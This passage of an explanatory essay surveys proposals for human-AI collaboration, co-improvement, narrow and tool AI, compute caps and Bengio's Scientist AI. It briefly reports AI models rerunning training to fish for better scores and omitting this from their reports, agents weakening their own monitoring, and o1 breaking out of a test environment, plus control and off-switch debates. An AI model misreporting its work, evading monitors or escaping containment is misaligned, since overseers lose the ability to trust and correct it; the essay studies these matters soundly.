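Unger and Narayanan favour a "bottom-up, market-driven approach" over waiting for governments to act. They report that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at full automation. Autor and Manyika (2025), in The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI*, suggest that the disappointment may be severe because a machine built to replace an expert, if it falls short, also works badly as a collaborative tool, hindering the expert who has to step in when it fails. Firms that have bought such a system therefore have good reason to try something else.

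This approach avoids Gans's objection, since nobody has to certify a tool as pro-worker. It is harder to reconcile with Acemoglu and colleagues' account of why firms automate. If owners gain from automation because it weakens their workers' bargaining position, they will buy too few collaborative agents even when those agents are more productive. The market-led plan can't resolve this conflict of interest between owners and workers, though it can correct mistakes about what is profitable.

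The best recent evidence partly supports each side. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI, which is what Unger and Narayanan would hope. They described few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic has been recruiting a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge. The expertise of people already in such jobs may well be gaining value, while fewer beginners get the chance to acquire it.

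## Compromises proposed inside Meta and Microsoft

Any employer can use AI to replace expertise or add to it, but the choice has unusual consequences at AI companies because their staff build the next AI. In late 2025, people at Meta and Microsoft proposed ways to pursue superintelligence without leaving humans out. Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta's FAIR research laboratory want researchers to stay involved in building it, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants to restrict what it can do.

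### What counts as self-improvement

AI researchers use "self-improvement" for everything from routine training to a machine that designs its own successors. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster sort these uses by which parts of itself a system changes: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its training data, its objective (the score that training is meant to raise), its architecture (the structure of its network) or its code.

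| Kind | What the system changes | Example | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Weights | Learning to predict the next word | Needs huge amounts of data and computing power |
| Self-training | Weights, data | Practising on its own answers to problems with checkable solutions | May score well without doing the task properly |
| Self-challenging | Weights, data | Setting itself new problems | Problems may be wrong or too alike |
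| Self-evaluation | Weights, data, objective | Grading its own answers against written principles | Its judgement may be unreliable |
| Self-modification | Weights, objective, architecture, code | AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms | Changes may be unsafe or incorrect |
| Recursive self-improvement | All five | The Gödel machine, a theoretical design | Making it work, and making it safe |

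Developers already rely on methods from the middle of the table, such as having models write training data and grade answers. Only the last row matches Good's intelligence explosion, and Weston and Foerster still called it theoretical in December 2025. An announcement of "self-improving AI" therefore means little unless the company explains what the system changes and whether anyone must approve the changes.

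### Research as a shared skill

Weston and Foerster propose co-improvement as an alternative to recursive self-improvement. People and AI would work together to choose problems, build tests, devise methods, run experiments, analyse errors and develop safety measures. Between them they could change all five parts of a system, so the plan is no less ambitious than recursive self-improvement. As in Engelbart's improvement loop, the researchers are also supposed to become more capable. Weston and Foerster call the abilities that people would gain with AI's help "co-superintelligence".

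Weston and Foerster propose making models good at collaboration the way developers made them good at programming, by building tests and training data for it. A test might measure how much a researcher's experiment improves after an hour's discussion with the model, rather than whether the model can finish the experiment alone. They expect such skills to improve faster if developers aim for them than if they come only from general progress.

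If co-improvement succeeds, they openly expect it to produce "a superintelligence system with ability to self-improve", the same result they expect from the path they criticise. Yet they also picture a world in which humans are "always a necessary" part of decision-making. A system that can improve itself doesn't need people for that, so the second statement is more convincing as a value judgement that people ought to take part than as a forecast.

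### Faster than what?

Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement is faster and safer than pursuing autonomous self-improvement. Their argument for speed starts from the history of AI, in which large advances often combined new data with a new method. Around 2012, for example, a huge collection of labelled pictures and a new neural network transformed image recognition. Researchers found these combinations only after many dead ends. Weston and Foerster expect people and AI to find the next one sooner together, because the two are currently good at different things.

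Two experiments in 2026 tested how far AI gets without people. The research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time, cut off their internet access and asked them to invent a better way to refine a trained model. Epoch compared their results with a recent technique that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol achieved 35 per cent of that technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after they allowed for its slower training and counted only the legitimate part of its method. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models therefore failed to match a self-training method that people had invented.

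GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch was finishing its study, did not match the original result, even though their training data probably included the technique. Fable 5 also failed to match it when the researchers gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

In the other experiment, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each paper, they had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional processor time. Each paper's authors then graded the agents' version, and the scores were 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human authors, but tested them on small samples and gave up too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration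 but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

The engineering went much better. Nearly all the coworkers whom Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Newer models still struggle with more ordinary work. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye set models tasks from their own jobs, including planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65 per cent. In November, Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard that Epoch sets for employees.

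These results fit the division of labour that Weston and Foerster want. Someone who had spent months on the question could have told the agent at hour five to test its first idea properly. But the experiment included no such person, so it can't show how much a partnership would have gained. It also didn't test the distinctive part of their proposal, that an agent trained to collaborate would be a better colleague than an ordinary one. To test that, a laboratory would have to spend the same amount training one model for collaboration and another for autonomy, then compare how much each achieved with researchers and alone.

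### What the companies report

AI companies give AI a large share of the credit for their recent research. In May 2026, *Automating AI Research*, in the newsletter Import AI by one of Anthropic's co-founders, described AI as good enough to automate a major part of the work and speed up the people doing the rest. OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues note that this claim does not appear in the 81-page document describing the system. Google is more restrained. The forecasting service FutureSearch notes that Google lists its warning levels for automated and accelerated AI research as "not reached" by its Gemini 4 Argon model.

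The most thorough outside check comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

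Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. The difference from 2 is trivial, but a reader of the public statement would probably have imagined a lower number.

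This is good evidence that people with AI can do AI research faster than before. It doesn't favour co-improvement over autonomy, because Anthropic achieved the increase with models it also builds to work alone. General progress can make models better partners too. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

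Researchers are also losing the ability to compare work done with and without AI, which they need to measure AI's contribution. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20 per cent slower in early 2025, but it could not rely on its follow-up experiment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that too many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who declined may well be the developers who benefit most from it.

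### Safer in what way?

The main safety argument for co-improvement is that people who take part in every step have more chances to notice a problem and change course. Epoch's experiment supports this. Fable 5 and Sol both repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. The reports alone would have misled a researcher, but one who worked alongside the models could have objected at the time. Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no significant cheating, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

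Weston and Foerster also hope that AI with superhuman ability in machine learning theory could help people build provably safe systems. The mathematics of 2026 makes such ability much easier to imagine. But a proof covers only what somebody has stated mathematically, and nobody has managed to state "does not harm people" that way.

They also argue that some harms arise because models are not capable enough. For example, a user can trick a model into breaking its rules because the model fails to detect the trick. Greater capability may solve that problem while creating others. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring in 2026 could do so only because they were capable enough to change it.

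The two claims are also in tension. If co-improvement brings superintelligence sooner, it leaves less time to learn how to control superintelligence unless safety research speeds up equally, which seems unlikely for now. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration mostly on tasks with clear answers, and many questions about a model's aims have no clear answer. Anthropic's researchers were still taking part in the work, yet in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

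It also matters which people are in the loop. Weston and Foerster want researchers to publish results openly, with limits where necessary, so that others can check and build on them. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic gave it unusual access but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. That may be a good safety reason, but withholding the evidence leaves the steering to the company's staff and a few outsiders.

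### When people become the slow part

Kwa, a METR researcher, analysed Anthropic's figures assuming that work other than programming can become a bottleneck. If half of a researcher's time originally went on such work, and faster programming can't substitute for it, even instant programming can only double output. People would then account for nearly all the time a project takes, and the company would have a strong reason to remove them. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that whoever automates AI research first could gain a decisive advantage.

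Whether removing people is worthwhile depends on how much their judgement improves a project's chance of success. Suppose a project needs 8 hours of AI work and 20 hours of people's time to choose and redirect that work, and 50% of such projects succeed. If the AI directs itself, the project no longer needs the 20 hours of people's time, but only 5% of projects succeed.

| | Hours per project | Projects per success | Hours per success |
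|---|---|---|---|
| Present AI with people | 28 | 2 | 56 |
| Present AI alone | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| AI ten times faster, with people | 20.8 | 2 | 41.6 |
| AI ten times faster, alone | 0.8 | 20 | 16 |

Keeping people involved clearly helps present AI. Once the AI is ten times faster, it does better without them, even with the same judgement, because it has time to fail often and try again.

The table assumes that computing power is free and that successes are obvious. If someone needs two hours to check each finished project, the faster AI takes 56 hours per success working alone and about 46 working with people, so the people are worth keeping after all. Companies therefore have a reason to retain researchers when models exaggerate their results. No one should want that reason to last, and it is weakest for tasks that a computer can score, such as making a program run faster.

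Weston and Foerster's proposal depends heavily on their claim about speed, because a company that believes the claim can keep people involved without giving anything up. They base the claim partly on AI not yet being mature enough to improve itself fully, so it stops holding when AI matures, much as Licklider's case for symbiosis does. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to automate AI research completely. But two months later Alexandr Wang, at Weston and Foerster's company, wrote that models would clearly be intelligent enough to do so.

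After that point, somebody has to accept slower progress for safety. A company could require a researcher's approval before any model changes how its successor learns, but it would risk losing ground to competitors without such a rule. Governments could impose the rule on everyone, or companies could agree on it and let outsiders check that they follow it. Weston and Foerster ask the AI community to "fully embrace" their vision. That appeal may persuade individual researchers, but it doesn't address what a company should do when a rival takes people out of its research process first.

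### Microsoft's narrower target

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, his essay of 6 November 2025 announcing Microsoft's superintelligence team, Suleyman made that competitive problem part of his case, writing that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. He also distinguished containing a superintelligence, which means securing and controlling it, from aligning it, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. He wrote that a system that kept improving would need both forever, and that he had met nobody with "a reassuring answer" about how to guarantee its safety.

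Others conclude from this that nobody should build a superintelligence. Suleyman wants to build a different kind, designed for particular problems, with limited autonomy and always subordinate to people. He hopes it will deliver almost all the benefits of AI without the most extreme risks. Narrowness should help with control, since a system that only diagnoses illness has little need to be able to break into computers. It helps less with misuse, because someone could use a narrow system that designs proteins to make a poison.

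Medicine is his model case. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 per cent of the cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as challenges, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at best and ordered many more expensive tests. These are written puzzles chosen for their difficulty, so the gap on ordinary patients is probably much smaller.

Suleyman presents the system as extra support for doctors and patients. But it is hard for a doctor to improve a diagnosis when the system is so much more accurate. A doctor who corrected a fifth of its errors would still make the results worse overall if they also overruled 4 per cent of its correct answers. The doctor would have to contribute in other ways, such as examining the patient or deciding with the patient whether a treatment is worth its side effects.

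His other examples are much less narrow. He promises everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which covers many domains and resembles Meta's personal superintelligence. His clean-energy system would work on materials, batteries, electricity grids and fusion. Even MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", software that coordinates other AI models, so it may be narrow only in how people use it. A mathematical result from 2026 also counts against the hope that narrow systems will deliver almost all the benefits, since the agents that proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture ran on Gemini 4, a general-purpose model.

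### A limit that someone could break

A limit is useful if outsiders can tell when Microsoft has broken it, and most of the limits in Suleyman's essay don't meet that standard. Systems that "tend towards" the domain-specific may still be general. "Real restrictions on autonomy" could mean anything from approval for every action to a weekly report. The promise that the AI "can't open a Pandora's Box" is absolute, but only a catastrophe would clearly prove that Microsoft had broken it. The promise to support and grow human roles instead of taking them away comes closest to meeting the standard, because people can count jobs, but Suleyman doesn't say whose jobs or over what period.

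On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page document is meant to guide how Microsoft AI develops its models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters (2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The code bans certain actions, and Microsoft has asked for comments on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

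A ban on a particular action improves on "tend towards" because testers can try to make a model take that action. But the rules are a draft for future models, so nobody can use them to accuse Microsoft of a breach in 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes them as boundaries for the company's in-house models, but Microsoft's products also run on models from other companies, including OpenAI. The rules also limit how a model behaves rather than what Microsoft builds, so a model that obeyed them perfectly could still be general, highly autonomous and able to do AI research.

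Suleyman has since spoken most plainly about the last ability, AI improving AI. Abhijith M B (2026) reports in *Really, really nervous* that he called it dangerous while Microsoft was racing to the frontier and putting AI agents into Windows 11. His warning is compatible with those agents, since running agents in an operating system is not recursive self-improvement, but they show how much autonomy the label "humanist" allows. A limit specific enough for violations to be identified might be that no Microsoft model may start or change another's training without a named employee's approval, with an outside auditor checking the records.

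### Only a new label?

Critics could call both proposals a change of label. By Bostrom's definition, a system that outperforms every doctor at diagnosis and does nothing else is not a superintelligence, and Google DeepMind's researchers already had a plainer name for it, "superhuman narrow AI". Microsoft thus gets the excitement of the larger word for a more modest product, while remaining free to build general models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, stretched the word further in November 2026 by defending it as a way to describe artificial intelligence (Quasim, 2026, *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*). The objection to Weston and Foerster is nearly the opposite, that they keep the original goal of a superintelligence able to improve itself and use "co" only to describe how to reach it.

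A label matters if it changes what developers train and test. A laboratory that rewarded models for making researchers better would get different models from one that rewarded them for finishing the research alone, even if both called the result superintelligence. Weston and Foerster's proposal can meet this standard, because outsiders could look for the tests and training data and see whether Meta's models did well on the tests. Epoch AI has started on the measurement by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. Researchers could rate collaboration on the same tasks.

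For Microsoft, the answer depends on what the company declines to build. Even a vague public commitment has some value, since journalists and employees can quote it back at the company, as Abhijith M B did. The commitment would have more value if Microsoft gave up a profitable general system because it exceeded the limits. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that Suleyman wants the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, which would include telling third parties how capable their models are. That disclosure would at least let others see such a choice.

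## Tool AI as an alternative to superintelligence

Suleyman's plan leaves Microsoft to decide how general and how autonomous its models become, whereas Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), wants governments to decide. Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. He thinks companies could build superintelligence within years, that nobody could control it, and that people can get almost everything they want from AI without it.

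### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre also uses the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. So far only people have had a high degree of all three. He thinks a machine that matched top experts on all three could replace people wholesale.

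If a system lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence, people keep some control over it. A system without autonomy can only inform people, who then decide what to do. A narrow system has known limits, so people know that a top chess program will play chess even though they can't predict its next move. People can catch the mistakes of a system with modest intelligence. They would lose all these means of control over a system with all three properties, which could also design its own successors. Aguirre expects such a system to lead to superintelligence, and compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, the fern could never enforce them.

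Aguirre supports the comparison by citing Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems which says, roughly, that a controller needs as many controls as the system has ways to vary. The law explains why nobody could direct everything a superintelligence does, but a person needs only one switch to turn a machine off. Aguirre's argument therefore depends on whether a superintelligence would let people use the switch, which can't be determined from Ashby's law.

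Aguirre would allow most systems that lack at least one of the properties. He calls them "Tool AI", using the term more broadly than usual to include some agents, such as self-driving cars. Systems with one strong property, such as the Go program AlphaGo or a program that bids in auctions, worry him least. Systems with two, such as a passive "oracle" that answers hard questions on any subject, need careful management. Developers could also combine narrow components into a system that is both general and capable, as long as people can follow what the components are doing.

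### Sorting real systems

Aguirre proposes five tiers of regulation. Several require a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below a permitted level.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Perhaps a safety case, depending on risk and use |
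| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limit on risk, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Any system above the computing caps | Banned until countries agree to lift the caps | Banned likewise |

The next table rates three real systems. The ratings are Aguirre's, except those for AlphaFold's autonomy and the car's intelligence, which are inferred from his definitions.

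| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Strong if it drives as well as an expert | 1 or 2 |

Other systems are harder to classify. Aguirre rates MuZero, a game-playing program, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in a stricter tier than GPT-4, even though people used GPT-4 for tasks as varied as legal questions and recipes. He also counts a system as autonomous if somebody can easily make it so. He rates GPT-4 as not autonomous, but he notes that developers can turn language models into agents by adding software around them, so the rating depends largely on what counts as "easily".

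There would be more serious arguments about the leading models of 2026. Companies sell them as agents and people use them for almost anything, so their tier depends on whether they match experts across a broad range of tasks. A company could cite Epoch AI's finding that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees, and a regulator could respond by citing the open mathematical problems that AI solved that year.

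Aguirre admits in a footnote that the properties are hard to keep apart, because pushing one very far tends to raise the others. A self-driving car, for example, needs broad knowledge of the world to drive reliably. To separate the properties, he suggests training models that plan poorly or that avoid questions about what to do. In another footnote, he says an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, because someone could use it to make a weapon. His three properties are therefore a better guide to the risk of losing control of AI than to the risk of misuse.

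### Computing caps and liability

The caps avoid some of these arguments because regulators can count computation. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre would start with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a system, about fifty times what GPT-4 took, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. In March 2025 no system had reached the training cap. The training total for a small model distilled from a large one would include the large one's training, so developers couldn't use distillation to get around the cap.

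The second cap limits how fast a system can run. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model used between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test, and that competent people solve such puzzles in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that speed, o3 would need about 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The cap would therefore let a model like o3 work about as fast as a person, but not a hundred times faster.

A more efficient model could have the same capabilities with less computation. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate applied to general models, a system that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train in 2025 would take about 10²⁵ in 2030, well below the cap. Aguirre accepts that regulators might have to keep lowering the cap or replace it with rules about capability. Lower caps would be harder to enforce because they would cover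 a growing number of ordinary computers.

Enforcement relies on the fact that few companies make advanced chips. Only ASML makes the machines that etch them, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Aguirre wants the chips to have security features like those in phones, so that a large cluster stops working unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission. A regulator could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away.

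The politics are harder than the engineering. The United States would pause training runs above the cap, then negotiate a treaty with China and other countries, which a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee. Aguirre expects the United States and China to see that they are racing to decide "which nation superintelligence gets first". But a government that believed it could control a superintelligence would have much less reason to sign.

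Liability law could change sooner. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and judges could order dangerous work to stop. Systems that are weak, narrow, passive, small or demonstrably safe would qualify for a "safe harbour", where the ordinary rules on fault apply. The safe harbour gives companies a reason to build tools, but liability can't fully deter a catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it owns. Aguirre agrees that preventing large disasters ultimately takes regulation.

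Aguirre also concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to find, and that this is a real drawback. He argues that people can always build AGI later but could not undo it, and that almost everyone would still benefit from it after a delay. This argument is reasonable for humanity as a whole, but not for someone who dies in the meantime of a disease that could have been cured.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

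In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend the institute to donors. The institute, a small research organisation, was working out how to give a future AGI goals that people could live with. Karnofsky wrote that even if a hundred of the world's most able people had checked such an AI's goals, the chance of disaster on switching it on would exceed 90 per cent. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer design.

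Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it or ask for another. An agent also calculates which action best serves some aim, but then carries it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these two steps in almost all software, so they could build a very powerful AI that does only the first. He thought such a tool would have no motives, and so no reason to deceive anyone. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some and explain why.

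He also considered the objection that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals. He replied that such a person would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to install carefully designed goals. His remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which is close to what Aguirre proposed thirteen years later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered that showing someone a plan is harder than it sounds. If a player asked Deep Blue why it had chosen a move, the full answer would be billions of possible continuations. Biologists would likewise be unable to follow why a tool had chosen one DNA sequence as a cure for cancer. If programmers told the tool to prefer plans that people can understand, it would have to predict how people will react to its explanations and choose the words that work best on them, which is already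 a way of acting on the world. For example, a tool that aimed to make users happy might persuade them to take drugs.

Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like Google Maps. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He accepted that a tool might be the best design but thought making one safe would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe.

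In the cancer example, biologists don't have to follow the tool's reasoning, because they can make the protein and test it, as they can with AlphaFold's predictions. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger for plans that nobody can try out first, such as a plan to reorganise a country's economy.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool AI may recommend its own use as an agent. Suppose a company asks a tool for the cheapest way to run a warehouse. The tool is one of the company's resources, so the best plan may be to let it run the warehouse. The tool could recommend this from an accurate estimate of the costs, without having any ambition.

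### Branwen's case for agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. Customers would rather have a task done for them than be told how to do it, and a person who must approve each step slows the work down.

Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a program's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because a person made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

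The other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a chemical becomes toxic, to within 1 milligram, and knows only that it lies between 0 and 1,000. If it tests doses at random, it needs on the order of a thousand tests. If it chooses each dose based on the last result, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten. Branwen adds what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act, and leaves out the harm the agent might do while learning.

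The argument about learning covers both the freedom to choose what to try and the freedom to act in the world, which people can separate. AlphaGo reached professional strength by studying human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. It needed the freedom to try moves on a simulated board, but not to act anywhere else. In the toxicity example, a tool could recommend each dose and a technician could run the test, and the laboratory would still need only ten tests. No information would be lost, and the delay from using a technician would hardly matter if each test took a week, though it would matter a great deal if each took a millisecond.

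Language models make tools and agents harder to separate. Branwen thought the risk of a tool developing agent-like planning was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, claims that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. The page also says developers have a business reason to build agents, because users want them.

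Branwen concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but expects that the pressure to use them will remain.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected AI to take the form of a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, which together could do anything a single superintelligent agent could do. A translation service might draw on more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person has, but its task would end when it delivered the translation.

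The collection could also improve itself. AI research consists of tasks, which AI will gradually automate along with every other kind of task. The technology would then improve faster and faster without any one program rewriting itself. A customer who needed something new could order it from a service that develops services. Drexler concluded that the incentives to build risky agents that transform themselves would be "remarkably small". He still expected dangers, since the same services could help criminals or someone building a dangerous agent.

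Drexler's slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), call his basic questions "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". His description has proved partly accurate. METR's study of Anthropic suggests he was right that automated research would speed up AI before any program could redesign itself alone. He also treated agents as one kind of service, so the success of programming agents doesn't refute him. But the leading companies built general models that do thousands of jobs, and Alexandr Wang's warning about self-improving AI suggests that the incentive to build it is substantial. Drexler's prescription leaves the gap Aguirre tries to fill, because developers who can profit from bounded services can also profit from other kinds of AI.

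### A scientist without goals

Aguirre would limit how many of the three properties a system has. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a general and intelligent system that would understand the world but have no goals. Goals are one of three things the paper says agency depends on, along with intelligence and "affordances", the actions open to a system.

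A Scientist AI has two parts, one that produces theories to explain the available data and one that answers questions by giving probabilities. Developers would train it to explain what people say instead of imitating it. If a politician claims that a bridge is safe, an AI trained to imitate learns to make the same claim, while a Scientist AI would consider why the politician made it. One possible explanation is that the bridge is unsafe and the politician is lying.

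Bengio and colleagues propose three uses. The system could help scientists, check what other AI agents are about to do, and eventually help people build superintelligence more safely. As a check on agents, it would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, using every plausible theory:

chance of harm = sum over all theories of (chance the theory is true × chance of harm if it is)

Suppose an agent wants to delete some old files. There is a 70 per cent chance that nobody uses them, in which case the risk of serious harm is 1 per cent. There is a 30 per cent chance that another program needs them, in which case the risk is 40 per cent. The overall risk is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 40, or 12.7 per cent. If the operator allows a risk of 5 per cent, the system blocks the deletion. A system that relied only on the likelier theory, that nobody uses the files, would have allowed it. But about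 seven times in eight the deletion would have done no serious harm, so a cautious limit makes the agent less useful.

Bengio and colleagues expect the design to become safer with more computing power, whereas they think today's AI tends to become more deceptive. They expect the improvement because the training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power brings the system closer to it. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power. Any real system will be an approximation, and even a small error matters if the system checks millions of actions.

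Bengio and colleagues also admit that somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask it how to achieve a goal, follow the answer, report what happened and ask again, and a short program could automate that loop. They rely on security and law, as well as technical safeguards, to prevent this kind of misuse. Aguirre's safe harbour for passive systems covers only those that stay largely passive "even under modest modification", so a capable Scientist AI would probably have to qualify another way, through proof that it is safe.

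Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from donors. LawZero has since published research on the design, including an overview for non-specialists. In July 2026 it presented a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would judge and block the actions of other models, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate "core components" of the system at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction on 10 November, so there was no finished Scientist AI to use instead of an agent.

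### Could not compete, or did not have to?

Branwen's prediction about incentives has held up well. The leading models now work as agents, and Anthropic's do several hours of work for every hour an employee works. But bounded tools are still useful. The program in the Swedish screening trial only scored mammograms for risk, and radiologists who used it found more cancers. The OpenAI model that wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts mostly received one prompt per problem and returned a text for people to check. This use is close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, even if OpenAI trained the model in ways that would also make it a good agent.

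Tools may have lost ground to agents because they can't compete, or because nobody required developers to build them. The market of 2026 is consistent with both explanations. The United States has not adopted Aguirre's caps or his liability rules, and a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence has not passed. Buyers could choose agents without paying for all the risk those agents posed to other people.

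Suppose an agent saves a company $100,000 a year more than a tool would, but causes an average of $150,000 a year in damage to outsiders. If the company pays for a tenth of the damage, it gains $85,000 by choosing the agent. If it has to pay for all of it, the agent would leave it $50,000 worse off, so it buys the tool. But if the damage averages $20,000, the company chooses the agent under either rule, and the tool can't compete for that job. Researchers need figures for savings and damage on each task to tell the two cases apart. The premiums insurers would charge to cover an agent's mistakes would be a good start.

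Agents have certainly done some damage. In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had tried to avoid detection. Nobody has yet totaled the damage from such incidents and compared it with what agents save.

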